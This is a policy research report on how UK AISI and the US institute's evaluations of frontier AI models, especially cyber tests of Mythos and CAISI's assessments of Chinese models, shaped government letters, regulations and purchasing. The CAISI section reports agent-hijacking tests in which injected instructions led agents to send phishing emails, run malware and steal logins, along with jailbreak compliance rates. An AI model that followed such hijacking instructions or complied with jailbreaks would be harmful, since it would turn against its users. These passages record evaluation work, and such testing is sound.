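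The ministers simplified the institute's finding, though. They referred to "capabilities", but the institute had measured only the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time within a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens. They also gave the doubling time as 4 months, while the institute's February estimate was 4.7. Over a year, doubling every 4 months gives eightfold growth, and doubling every 4.7 months gives about sixfold (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). The ministers may have had a newer estimate that took Mythos into account, since the institute later wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both exceeded the earlier trend. The five months that Narayan cited in September is the February figure rounded to the nearest month.

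The letter also omits the limits of the tests, so business leaders who read nothing else would not learn that the simulated networks had no defenders. The Record, a cyber security news outlet, pointed out that the institute had stressed significant limitations that made it hard to compare its results with real threats.

The letter from Kendall and Jarvis repeated existing advice, telling businesses that the steps to take against AI-driven attacks were "the same cyber hygiene measures" as for traditional ones. It asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate, and everyone to sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. The institute had also recommended Cyber Essentials in its evaluation, but the scheme belongs to the NCSC, so this is not evidence that ministers took the advice from the institute. The ministers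 did use its findings to explain why businesses should act now.

### Joint work with the NCSC

UK AISI had started working on advice for defenders before Anthropic announced Mythos. Its *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, published shortly before that announcement, introduced a post the institute had written with the NCSC. The post covers three ways defenders can use AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

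In an interview with BCS, the professional body for computing, the NCSC confirmed that it works closely with the institute where their jobs overlap, particularly on models with strong cyber abilities. It said that AI safety testing is largely the institute's responsibility. The institute described the same division of labour in May, saying that it tracks how fast AI is improving at cyber tasks, "to help inform how governments prepare for frontier AI", and works with bodies like the NCSC, which publish advice to businesses.

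This arrangement makes the institute's influence harder to see, because the advice comes out under the NCSC's name. But the institute can't be credited with everything the NCSC published that spring. On 1 May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent software updates as AI helped people find flaws faster. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, he attributed the danger to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The institute's most striking finding was about a model attacking without such a person guiding each step, so this part of his warning doesn't look like a paraphrase of the evaluation.

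### The regulators

Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote on 21 April to the operators of essential services that it oversees. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), Natalie Black, an Ofcom director, linked to the institute's evaluation and told operators to assess the risks from frontier models and take "appropriate mitigating action". She added that Ofcom would contact them to review their progress. The institute's findings therefore did inform a regulator's work, as Baroness Lloyd had told peers they would.

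But Black wrote that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model the institute had tested before, where the ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, had written "substantially". Neither word appears in the published evaluation, but each fits part of it. The institute reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. The difference suggests that somebody at Ofcom read the evaluation, or a summary of it, and didn't just copy the ministers' sentence. But Black also cited the ministers' letter, so the institute was not her only reason for writing.

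She told operators to follow their existing security obligations, the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (a standard checklist for essential services) and an NCSC note on frontier AI, but imposed no new duties. The link to the note leads to a post called "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI", which is very probably the one the institute helped write.

The financial authorities followed on 15 May. The Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) told banks and other regulated firms to make sure their boards understood the risks, fix vulnerabilities faster and check their suppliers, including the open-source software they use. The three authorities wrote in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

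The authorities didn't name the institute in the text. They referred firms to the NCSC and to an industry group on operational resilience, and their reading list includes the same NCSC post on cyber defenders. They also went beyond the Mythos evaluation in describing the threat, writing that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and scale and at lower cost. The institute had compared the models with human experts, but it did not compare costs in its evaluation. In the version published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the words "cyber capabilities" in that passage carry a link. If it leads to the institute's evaluation, the authorities relied on the institute more directly than their wording suggests.

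### Money, Parliament and the government's own code

Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience on 22 April at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Jarvis (2026) gave several reasons for the government's concern, including the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and the more than 200 nationally significant incidents the NCSC had handled in the previous year. He mentioned that the institute had tested Mythos but did not give the results. Governments rarely find £90 million in two weeks, so officials had probably planned at least some of this spending before Mythos appeared.

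In Parliament, ministers talked more about the institute's access to models than about what it had found. Access is useful, but it doesn't give anyone a finding to base a decision on. In the May exchange about the cyber bill, Narayan called the institute "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with every frontier company before deployment, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). A minister similarly told the Lords on 16 June that the institute had had early access to Fable as well as Mythos.

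The institute's staff had a more practical role in scanning the government's software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons at which teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to look for weaknesses in code that departments had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, led the work, and specialists from the institute and the NCSC took part.

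Each team built its own system. One team passed every repository through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's conclusions, and a person checked the results. Another ran conventional scanning tools first, then used a model to investigate the leads they produced. Together the teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting people's time. One weakness could have let an outsider run their own code on a machine used to build a government service by posting a specially written comment. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. They already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place.

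The government credited the institute with one general lesson from the project. The institute's research had suggested that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code when the system around them is well designed, and the hackathons confirmed this. A department deciding what to buy may therefore not need the most expensive model.

On 12 October the government announced it would extend the work. The Cabinet Office said two pilots had by then helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities and to detect possible threats. The institute was one of four bodies that issued the press release, so the claim is partly its own account of its success. Nobody outside government seems to have audited the total.

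### Was it the institute or Anthropic?

Anthropic's announcement could have prompted most of these responses without the institute's help. The research group Epoch AI noted that the company considered Mythos dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. In his speech, Jarvis began his account of Mythos with Anthropic's "revelation" and the thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that the model had found in major operating systems. The institute's evaluation does not include those results. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) also presented the ministers' letter as a response to the announcement of new models.

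The timing also supports this explanation. The institute estimated in February that progress on cyber tasks had sped up sharply, but ministers did not write to businesses about it until April, the week after Anthropic's announcement. If the estimate alone had been enough to prompt them, they could have written two months earlier.

On the other hand, a company's warning about its own product is weak evidence by itself. Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating, and the security expert Bruce Schneier, among others, cautioned against overstating the immediate threat. A test by a government body gave ministers a reason to take the claims seriously without relying on Anthropic's word. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the institute gave the government "an independently verified, robust assessment". Without it, they might plausibly have written a vaguer letter or waited longer, but no public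 draft or official's account shows this.

The institute had Mythos before its release, so it may also have warned ministers before the public knew about the model. If officials began drafting the letter before 7 April, Anthropic's announcement would be a much less convincing explanation for it. But the institute could test the model only because Anthropic provided it, so the two explanations are not fully separate.

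The announcement could explain every item except the joint post with the NCSC, which was published earlier. The table gives a verdict for each decision.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC post on frontier AI and cyber defence | Before 7 April | Used | The institute helped to write it |
| Ministers' letter to businesses | 15 April | Used | It cites the Mythos test and the institute's estimate of progress |
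| Ofcom's letter to essential services | 21 April | Used | It cites the evaluation as a reason to act |
| £90 million for cyber resilience | 22 April | Named | Jarvis mentioned the test but none of its results |
| Financial authorities' statement | 15 May | Used, but weakly | It recommends the joint post without naming the institute |
| Extension of AI scanning of government systems | 12 October | Used | It builds on a pilot that drew on the institute's staff and research |

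These are the clearest cases so far in the British record of the institute's work being used, but the decisions were modest. The two letters and the financial authorities' statement mostly told organisations to follow existing advice. The extension of the scanning work changed what the government itself does, but the institute's contribution to that change is hard to separate from that of the NCSC and the departments.

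DSIT's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI dates from January 2025, before the Mythos evaluation, so that evaluation could not have influenced it. The institute's earlier work might have. Checking this would require comparing the draft in the 2024 call for views with the final code and the government's response, and this report gives no verdict on the code without that comparison.

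### The power to test models for child abuse images

UK AISI makes a bolder claim about child protection, saying in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it "has helped to shape" new legislation. The legislation would let authorised organisations test, under strict conditions, whether an AI model can produce images of child sexual abuse. UK AISI says it came alongside a safety protocol on preventing such images, which the institute published with Thorn, an American child safety organisation, on 17 December 2025.

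This is one of the few statements in which the institute links itself to a specific change in the law, though "helped to shape" is vague about the institute's role.

It is a crime to make or possess AI-generated child abuse images, whatever the purpose, so a developer testing whether a model would refuse to produce them risked breaking the law if it did not refuse. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, explains that developers therefore could not carry out safety tests, and that the authorities could remove images only after someone had made and shared them.

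In November 2025 the government proposed to solve the problem by amending the Crime and Policing Bill. The technology secretary and the home secretary would be able to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. It gives the example of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. The amendment would allow testing but not require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

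The protocol with Thorn probably did not shape the amendment, because it came out a month later, though the two organisations may have shared drafts with officials before it was published. Thorn (2025) describes it as a framework covering the whole life of an AI system, from training to the hosting and moderation of content, which is much broader than permission to run a test. The institute's staff could also reach the people writing the law through the criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. The staff test models for dangerous abilities every day and would have understood the legal problem well.

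So would the developers, who needed the protection, and the IWF. With its announcement, the government published the IWF's latest figures, which showed that reports of AI-generated abuse images had more than doubled. The charity had also campaigned on related law, and in *New AI child sexual abuse laws announced following IWF campaign* it took credit for an earlier measure in the same bill, a new offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI models designed to generate abuse images. That offence is aimed at people who build tools for abuse, while the testing power is for people trying to prevent it, so the IWF's success with the offence does not show that it asked for the testing power.

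The IWF's public comments on the testing power are more restrained. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, welcomed "the move to allow designated authorities like the IWF to test AI models", according to Police Professional's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, but did not claim to have proposed it. The same article reports that 78% of people in a survey thought AI companies should have to test for harms before releasing a product, a stricter requirement than the amendment imposes.

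The institute's claim is plausible, but so far it rests on the institute's own word. It is too early for a verdict of "no trace found", which requires searching the documents most likely to contain a trace: the explanatory notes to the amendment, its impact assessment and the debates in both Houses. A minister's statement to Parliament that the institute had identified the legal problem would be good evidence, as would a Home Office statement about who first suggested the power.

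The cyber claims were easier to confirm because the institute had produced test results that others could quote. Ofcom, which has its own legal duties and no need to promote the institute, quoted them within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. In the child protection case, the institute has not pointed to any finding that lawmakers used. If it contributed advice on how to write a workable exemption, that advice may have influenced the final law more than the Mythos test influenced the letters, without leaving anything in the text that an outsider would recognise.

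## The US institute under the Biden administration

For most of its time under President Biden, US AISI had no published test results for officials to quote, unlike its British counterpart. The White House still kept adding to the institute's duties, and officials wrote it into several federal documents before it had any findings that could have shaped them.

### What the director claimed

Elizabeth Kelly, US AISI's director, made her most specific claims on 31 July 2024 in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She said "there has not been a deadline missed" under Biden's executive order on AI. She expected to finalise the institute's guidelines on preventing misuse of AI models later that year. She also said its testing work would "help inform" questions raised by a planned rule that would require companies to tell the government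 about their largest models.

Only the last of these is about influence on a government decision, and it was a forecast. The Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of the Commerce Department, was still writing the rule. President Trump revoked the order behind the rule less than six months later. Only the bureau's drafting papers would show whether it took the institute's advice in the meantime.

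The claim about deadlines is mostly fair. The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, and the Commerce Department released five products that day, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). But Biden had told NIST to "establish" guidelines, and the misuse guidelines were only a draft.

Credit for these products is less clear. The Washington AI Network's *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024) describes them as "led by the Institute", but at least two were companions to older NIST frameworks, and Biden had assigned those two to NIST before the institute existed.

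### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, days before his administration announced the institute. In the sections on the safety of advanced models, the White House assigned tasks to the commerce secretary, "acting through the Director" of NIST. Kelly had worked on the order at the White House before she joined the institute, but the institute itself could not have influenced it, so the verdict is "no trace found".

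The order could still have given the institute's later work legal force. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. That threshold was about ten times the number of operations used to train the largest models then on sale. NIST was to write the guidance for red-teaming. Until it did, companies would report the results of their own tests for dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons.

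The institute took on much of this work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's February 2024 announcement of the institute's leaders included a statement that the "first priority" would be the tasks Biden had given NIST. At that stage, the White House was shaping the institute's work, not the other way round.

### The budget office's memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI. It published a draft of its first memorandum on this on 1 November 2023 and closed the comment period on 5 December, two months before the institute had a director. The dates are from *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB's response to the 208 submissions it received.

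The final version, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies that had not put testing and other safeguards in place by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. The document referred agencies to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which predates the institute, but gave the institute no part in governing, testing or buying AI. The verdict is again "no trace found".

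The second memorandum, on purchasing and dated 24 September, does mention US AISI (OMB, 2024). Agencies buying generative AI for general use had to obtain testing documents from the seller. They could accept documentation of US AISI's own tests "as contributing to compliance", but had to ask for more where appropriate. The verdict is therefore "named". The institute had not yet published a test that an agency could use in this way.

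The demand for sellers' test results had other origins. In March, OMB had already encouraged agencies to require red-teaming results in generative AI contracts. According to MeriTalk, a senior official told reporters that more than 60 public comments had "informed a lot of the work" in the September memorandum. OMB also consulted other agencies throughout, so the institute may have helped write the sentence about itself.

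One OMB passage appears to draw on NIST's work. It lists the risks that sellers' documents should cover, using unusual labels such as "Human-AI Configuration" and "Confabulation", meaning false content. NIST used the same labels in its generative AI profile, released in July 2024. Kelly listed the profile among the things "we released", but it belonged to NIST's older programme on AI risk. There is a good case for giving NIST the verdict "used", but the institute's contribution to the profile is unclear.

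### The National Security Memorandum

Biden gave US AISI its largest role on 24 October 2024, in his National Security Memorandum on AI. The White House (2024) made the institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing of frontier models. The institute would lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for risks from systems acting on their own. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risks, and agencies considering AI for their own national security work would evaluate it themselves.

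The memorandum also set up channels through which findings could reach decision-makers:

- Within 180 days, US AISI was to seek to test at least two frontier models before release and share the results with the president's national security adviser.
- In the same period, it was to issue guidance for developers and recommend ways to measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding.
- Within 270 days, and every year after that, it was to report to the president on its findings and on whether any fixes had worked.
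- Other agencies that tested AI systems were to send it their results within 30 days.

The first two deadlines fell on 22 April 2025 and the third on 21 July, all after Biden had left office, so his officials had almost no time to use the route for influence that his White House had created.

The Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience at George Mason University counted more than twenty mentions of the institute in the memorandum. These mentions show that White House officials valued the institute, or at least needed someone to do the work, but not that anything it had learned about AI changed what those officials wrote.

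The timing supports this reading. NIST's news list places a joint pre-deployment test with UK AISI between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025, after the memorandum. The dangers that officials listed for testing also had an earlier source, Biden's 2023 order, which defined the models of concern by their potential to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. One addition was a test of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. That idea may have come from the institute's scientists, but AI companies and outside researchers were discussing it too.

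The institute influenced the memorandum in one modest way, or at least made part of it easier to carry out. US AISI had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before the memorandum ordered tests of two models, FedScoop reported. Its staff may also have given advice that left no trace. Kelly had recently worked with the White House officials who dealt with AI, and the careful division of work between agencies looks like the result of negotiation. But such advice would have shaped the institute's own job, not what the government believed about AI. The verdict is "named".

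### The TRAINS taskforce

When the White House issued the memorandum, it promised "strengthened and streamlined mechanisms" for US AISI to work with the intelligence agencies and the defence and energy departments. Less than four weeks later, on 20 November 2024, the institute announced that it would chair TRAINS, the taskforce of federal agencies on national security testing.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's members would jointly develop tests and assess risks. They included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. One of these, PNNL (2024), published its own account of joining, which supports the institute's claim that other agencies took part.

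NIST presented the TRAINS taskforce as carrying out the memorandum. The White House had ordered the agencies to coordinate their testing with the institute but did not specify a taskforce there, so the taskforce may have been the institute's idea. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the institute would "continue to lead by centralizing" the government's expertise, but her claim can't be tested because she didn't name a decision that this would improve.

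The verdict for the taskforce itself is "named". Chairing it gave US AISI regular access to officials who had classified knowledge and held powers it lacked. Only closed records could show whether those officials acted on what the institute told them.

### The misuse guidelines and their critics

The institute's main policy product was NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models for purposes such as cyberattacks or making weapons. The first draft had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Kelly hoped customers would also use the guidelines to press AI suppliers, and she agreed with her interviewer that a bank's technology chief could read them and then ask a supplier whether it followed them.

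Outside groups used public comments to try to influence the institute. The Center for Data Innovation, in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked it to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents and to include a way of reporting misuse after release. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted it to acknowledge that no one could yet measure these risks well, and suggested that it label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

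The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the institute had revised it in response to the comments and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The White House had requested guidance on these subjects in the October memorandum, so it may have influenced this part of the guidelines, although the notice links the draft to the 2023 order.

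Some commenters then claimed credit of their own. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) more cautiously welcomed changes "aligned with our earlier feedback", including more detail on timelines. That wording leaves open whether others had asked for the same changes or the institute had already planned them. For example, the Center for Data Innovation requested incident reporting in September 2024, but Kelly had said in July that the guidelines already emphasised it. In its announcement, NIST (2025) thanked "a variety of stakeholders" without saying who had prompted which changes.

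In the October memorandum, the White House told US AISI to build on the guidelines issued under the 2023 order. It also told federal agencies that develop certain biological or chemical models for public use to adopt the institute's safety guidance on those subjects, where feasible, once it was published. That could have turned voluntary advice into government practice. But Kelly planned to finalise the guidelines in 2024 and did not, and NIST's news list up to late 2026 shows no final version. The verdict is "named", because the White House referred to the guidelines without drawing on their content.

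### How outsiders judged the first year

Independent assessments mostly described what the institute had set up. When Kelly left in February 2025, a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2025) listed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the work with other countries' institutes. The agreements are an achievement, but they cover fewer developers than Kelly described the previous July, when she said the institute had commitments from "all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests. The report did not credit the institute with changing any federal policy.

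The George Mason researchers were positive about the institute's role but doubted that the science was ready. They wrote that turning principles into benchmarks remained a "fundamental challenge". SIIA made a similar criticism, although it represents companies with an interest in less demanding guidelines. The Center for AI Policy, which favoured stronger safety measures, praised the second draft as structured and pragmatic. None of these judgments depends on whether officials had used the institute's findings, of which there had been very few.

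### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later gave the reason, calling Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". This criticized Biden's approach to regulation, not any of US AISI's test results. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation.

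| Text or arrangement | Verdict on US AISI's influence | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No trace found | Revoked in January 2025 |
| OMB memorandum on using AI | No trace found | Defunct |
| OMB memorandum on buying AI | Named | Defunct |
| National Security Memorandum | Named | Still listed as enacted in 2026 |
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | None, as companies made the decision | CAISI worked with both after the renaming |
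| TRAINS | Named | More than 10 agencies by May 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Named | No final version |

AGORA, the policy archive, marks the order and both OMB memoranda as defunct, but not the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). This is weak evidence that officials still follow the memorandum, because they can ignore a document that remains in force.

The wording of CAISI's new mandate is better evidence. It makes the center industry's main government contact for testing, nearly the same role that Biden's White House had given US AISI eight months earlier. The three risks it gives as examples are the first three on Biden's list, in the same order. The examples do not include the fourth risk, systems acting on their own, or the tests for discrimination and threats to civil liberties that Biden's officials had wanted where appropriate.

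Some observers had expected continuity. In *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law firm Covington pointed to AI measures from Trump's first term. After the renaming, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group wanted Congress to give the center more resources and authority, so it had reason to stress the center's bipartisan support.

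The survival of these roles is stronger evidence of the institute's value than the original assignments were. Trump's officials had no loyalty to an institute Biden had created and had cancelled much of the policy around it, yet they kept its contacts with companies and its work on national security risks. They may have valued its early tests, or wanted a team of specialists for their own purposes. In July 2025, America's AI Action Plan gave that team new work, including evaluating Chinese models and helping federal agencies choose AI systems.

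## CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models and federal purchasing

The White House named CAISI in 16 recommendations of its July 2025 plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. CAISI was to lead three of them, host regular meetings under a fourth, and share the work with other agencies or support them in the rest. Most of the findings CAISI has published since then concern Chinese models, so those findings are the best place to look for American decisions that rely on its tests.

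### The tasks and their results

The results below come from NIST's March 2026 slides and its later news list, except for the data-centre draft, which appears in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

| Task in the Action Plan | CAISI's role | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Lead | Evaluations of DeepSeek (2025) and Kimi K2 Thinking |
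| Assess adversaries' AI: capabilities, adoption, security flaws, possible backdoors | Lead | The same two, plus DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Test frontier models for national security risks with their developers | Lead | Agreements with three developers, with results shared in confidence |
| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | Host | Webinars run by another NIST laboratory |
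| Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | Shared | Draft guidelines for evaluators in general |
| Build and update national security tests | Shared | The TRAINS taskforce |
| Help American developers protect their AI from attackers and insiders | Shared | Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Set standards for high-security data centres | Shared | A first NIST draft |
| Include AI in standards for responding to incidents | Shared | Key practices for incidents in training and evaluation |
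| Recruit leading AI researchers | Shared | No document expected |
| Six others: intelligence on foreign projects, an assurance standard for intelligence agencies, a research programme on controlling AI, a hackathon, a centre for sharing threat information, revised incident playbooks | Shared or advisory | Nothing on NIST's list |

Other agencies lead several of the tasks in the last row and may have published their results elsewhere or classified them. Gaps like these are common across the plan. According to the Wilson Center, by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. The center could not verify progress on another 33.

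The idea of testing Chinese models for party propaganda may have come from outside government. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Michael Depp welcomed the task and wrote that "this mirrors a recommendation we submitted" that March. However, "this" may instead refer to a further step he had just proposed, helping others to retrain the models without the propaganda.

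### What CAISI found

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Another American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use.

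The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker slips an AI agent instructions that divert it from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

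In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's own results are more mixed, with the two models tied at 40% on one cyber benchmark but Kimi ahead 50.5% to 36.7% on the other.

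The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, produced the figure that is easiest to quote. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. To combine results from different benchmarks, it borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

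p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14), so it should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance. DeepSeek scored close to GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

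By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American ones that were only two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, which makes it less likely that their questions were in the model's training data. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark to check its own set-up. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, but a single figure does not show how much the gap varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but 32% on the hardest cyber challenges, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight, and other weights would change the estimated lag. It also had to estimate DeepSeek's cyber score from part of the test.

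CAISI finished its next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July. GLM-5.2, from the company formerly called Zhipu, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. It matched an American model about six months older overall, and one about four months older on cyber tasks. It seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) added that people who run such a model themselves can still get round its safeguards, so jailbreak results are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with it.

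The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on this test and the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

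The institutes called these results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They switched off the American models' safeguards but did not need to for Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore shows the most each model can do, which for the American models is more than the public can get from them.

Other researchers have questioned the focus on how far China is behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CNAS (2026) argued for judging risk "in absolute terms", by what Chinese systems can do. On that view, the one attack Kimi K3 completed matters more than its average result.

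### Who has used the results

Much of Washington's case against Chinese AI is older than CAISI's tests.

| Date | Event | Link to CAISI's published evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House committee reports on DeepSeek | Too early for any |
| 23 July 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | Too early; it ordered the tests |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes its first evaluation | |
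| 29 April 2026 | Two House committees open an investigation | Main stated concerns are copying and adoption |
| 26 June 2026 | A senator writes to the White House | Cites both DeepSeek evaluations |
| 20 November 2026 | The two House committees report | Cites a finding about Zhipu's model |

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, changed its answers to match Chinese Communist Party propaganda and had very probably copied American models. The committee wanted the government, in CyberScoop's words, to "double down on export controls". CAISI's finding on party narratives supported the propaganda allegation, but it came five months later, so it could not have prompted the allegation.

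State and federal agency bans on Chinese AI, and bills to keep it off government devices, need the same check. Any that came before 30 September 2025 cannot have been based on a published CAISI evaluation. Later ones can be checked for a citation or a distinctive figure such as the 94%.

One CAISI figure has spread at least as far as a think tank. In a June 2026 report quoted by the Washington Times (2026), the think tank CNAS wrote that DeepSeek-based agents are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The number matches CAISI's September 2025 result, which came from DeepSeek models older than V4 Pro. CNAS also urged the government to publish risk assessments of Chinese systems, which was already CAISI's job.

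Among elected officials, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made the clearest use of the evaluations. After reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its results, Budd (2026) wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible". He credited CAISI with a leading role in showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones, and with exposing DeepSeek's security flaws so that businesses could "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". His footnotes cite the evaluations of September 2025 and May 2026.

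The letter is good evidence that the evaluations reached Senator Budd's office and that someone there thought them worth defending. Budd was asking an administration of his own party to reconsider, so he had little to gain from flattering the center. But he used the findings to argue for CAISI's work and did not mention any law, ban or purchase that they had changed. He also gave no evidence that businesses had avoided Chinese models. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told House investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

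CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the letter. Budd may have helped bring that about, but the timing is the only evidence for it, and it would be a case of a senator influencing CAISI's freedom to publish rather than CAISI influencing a government decision.

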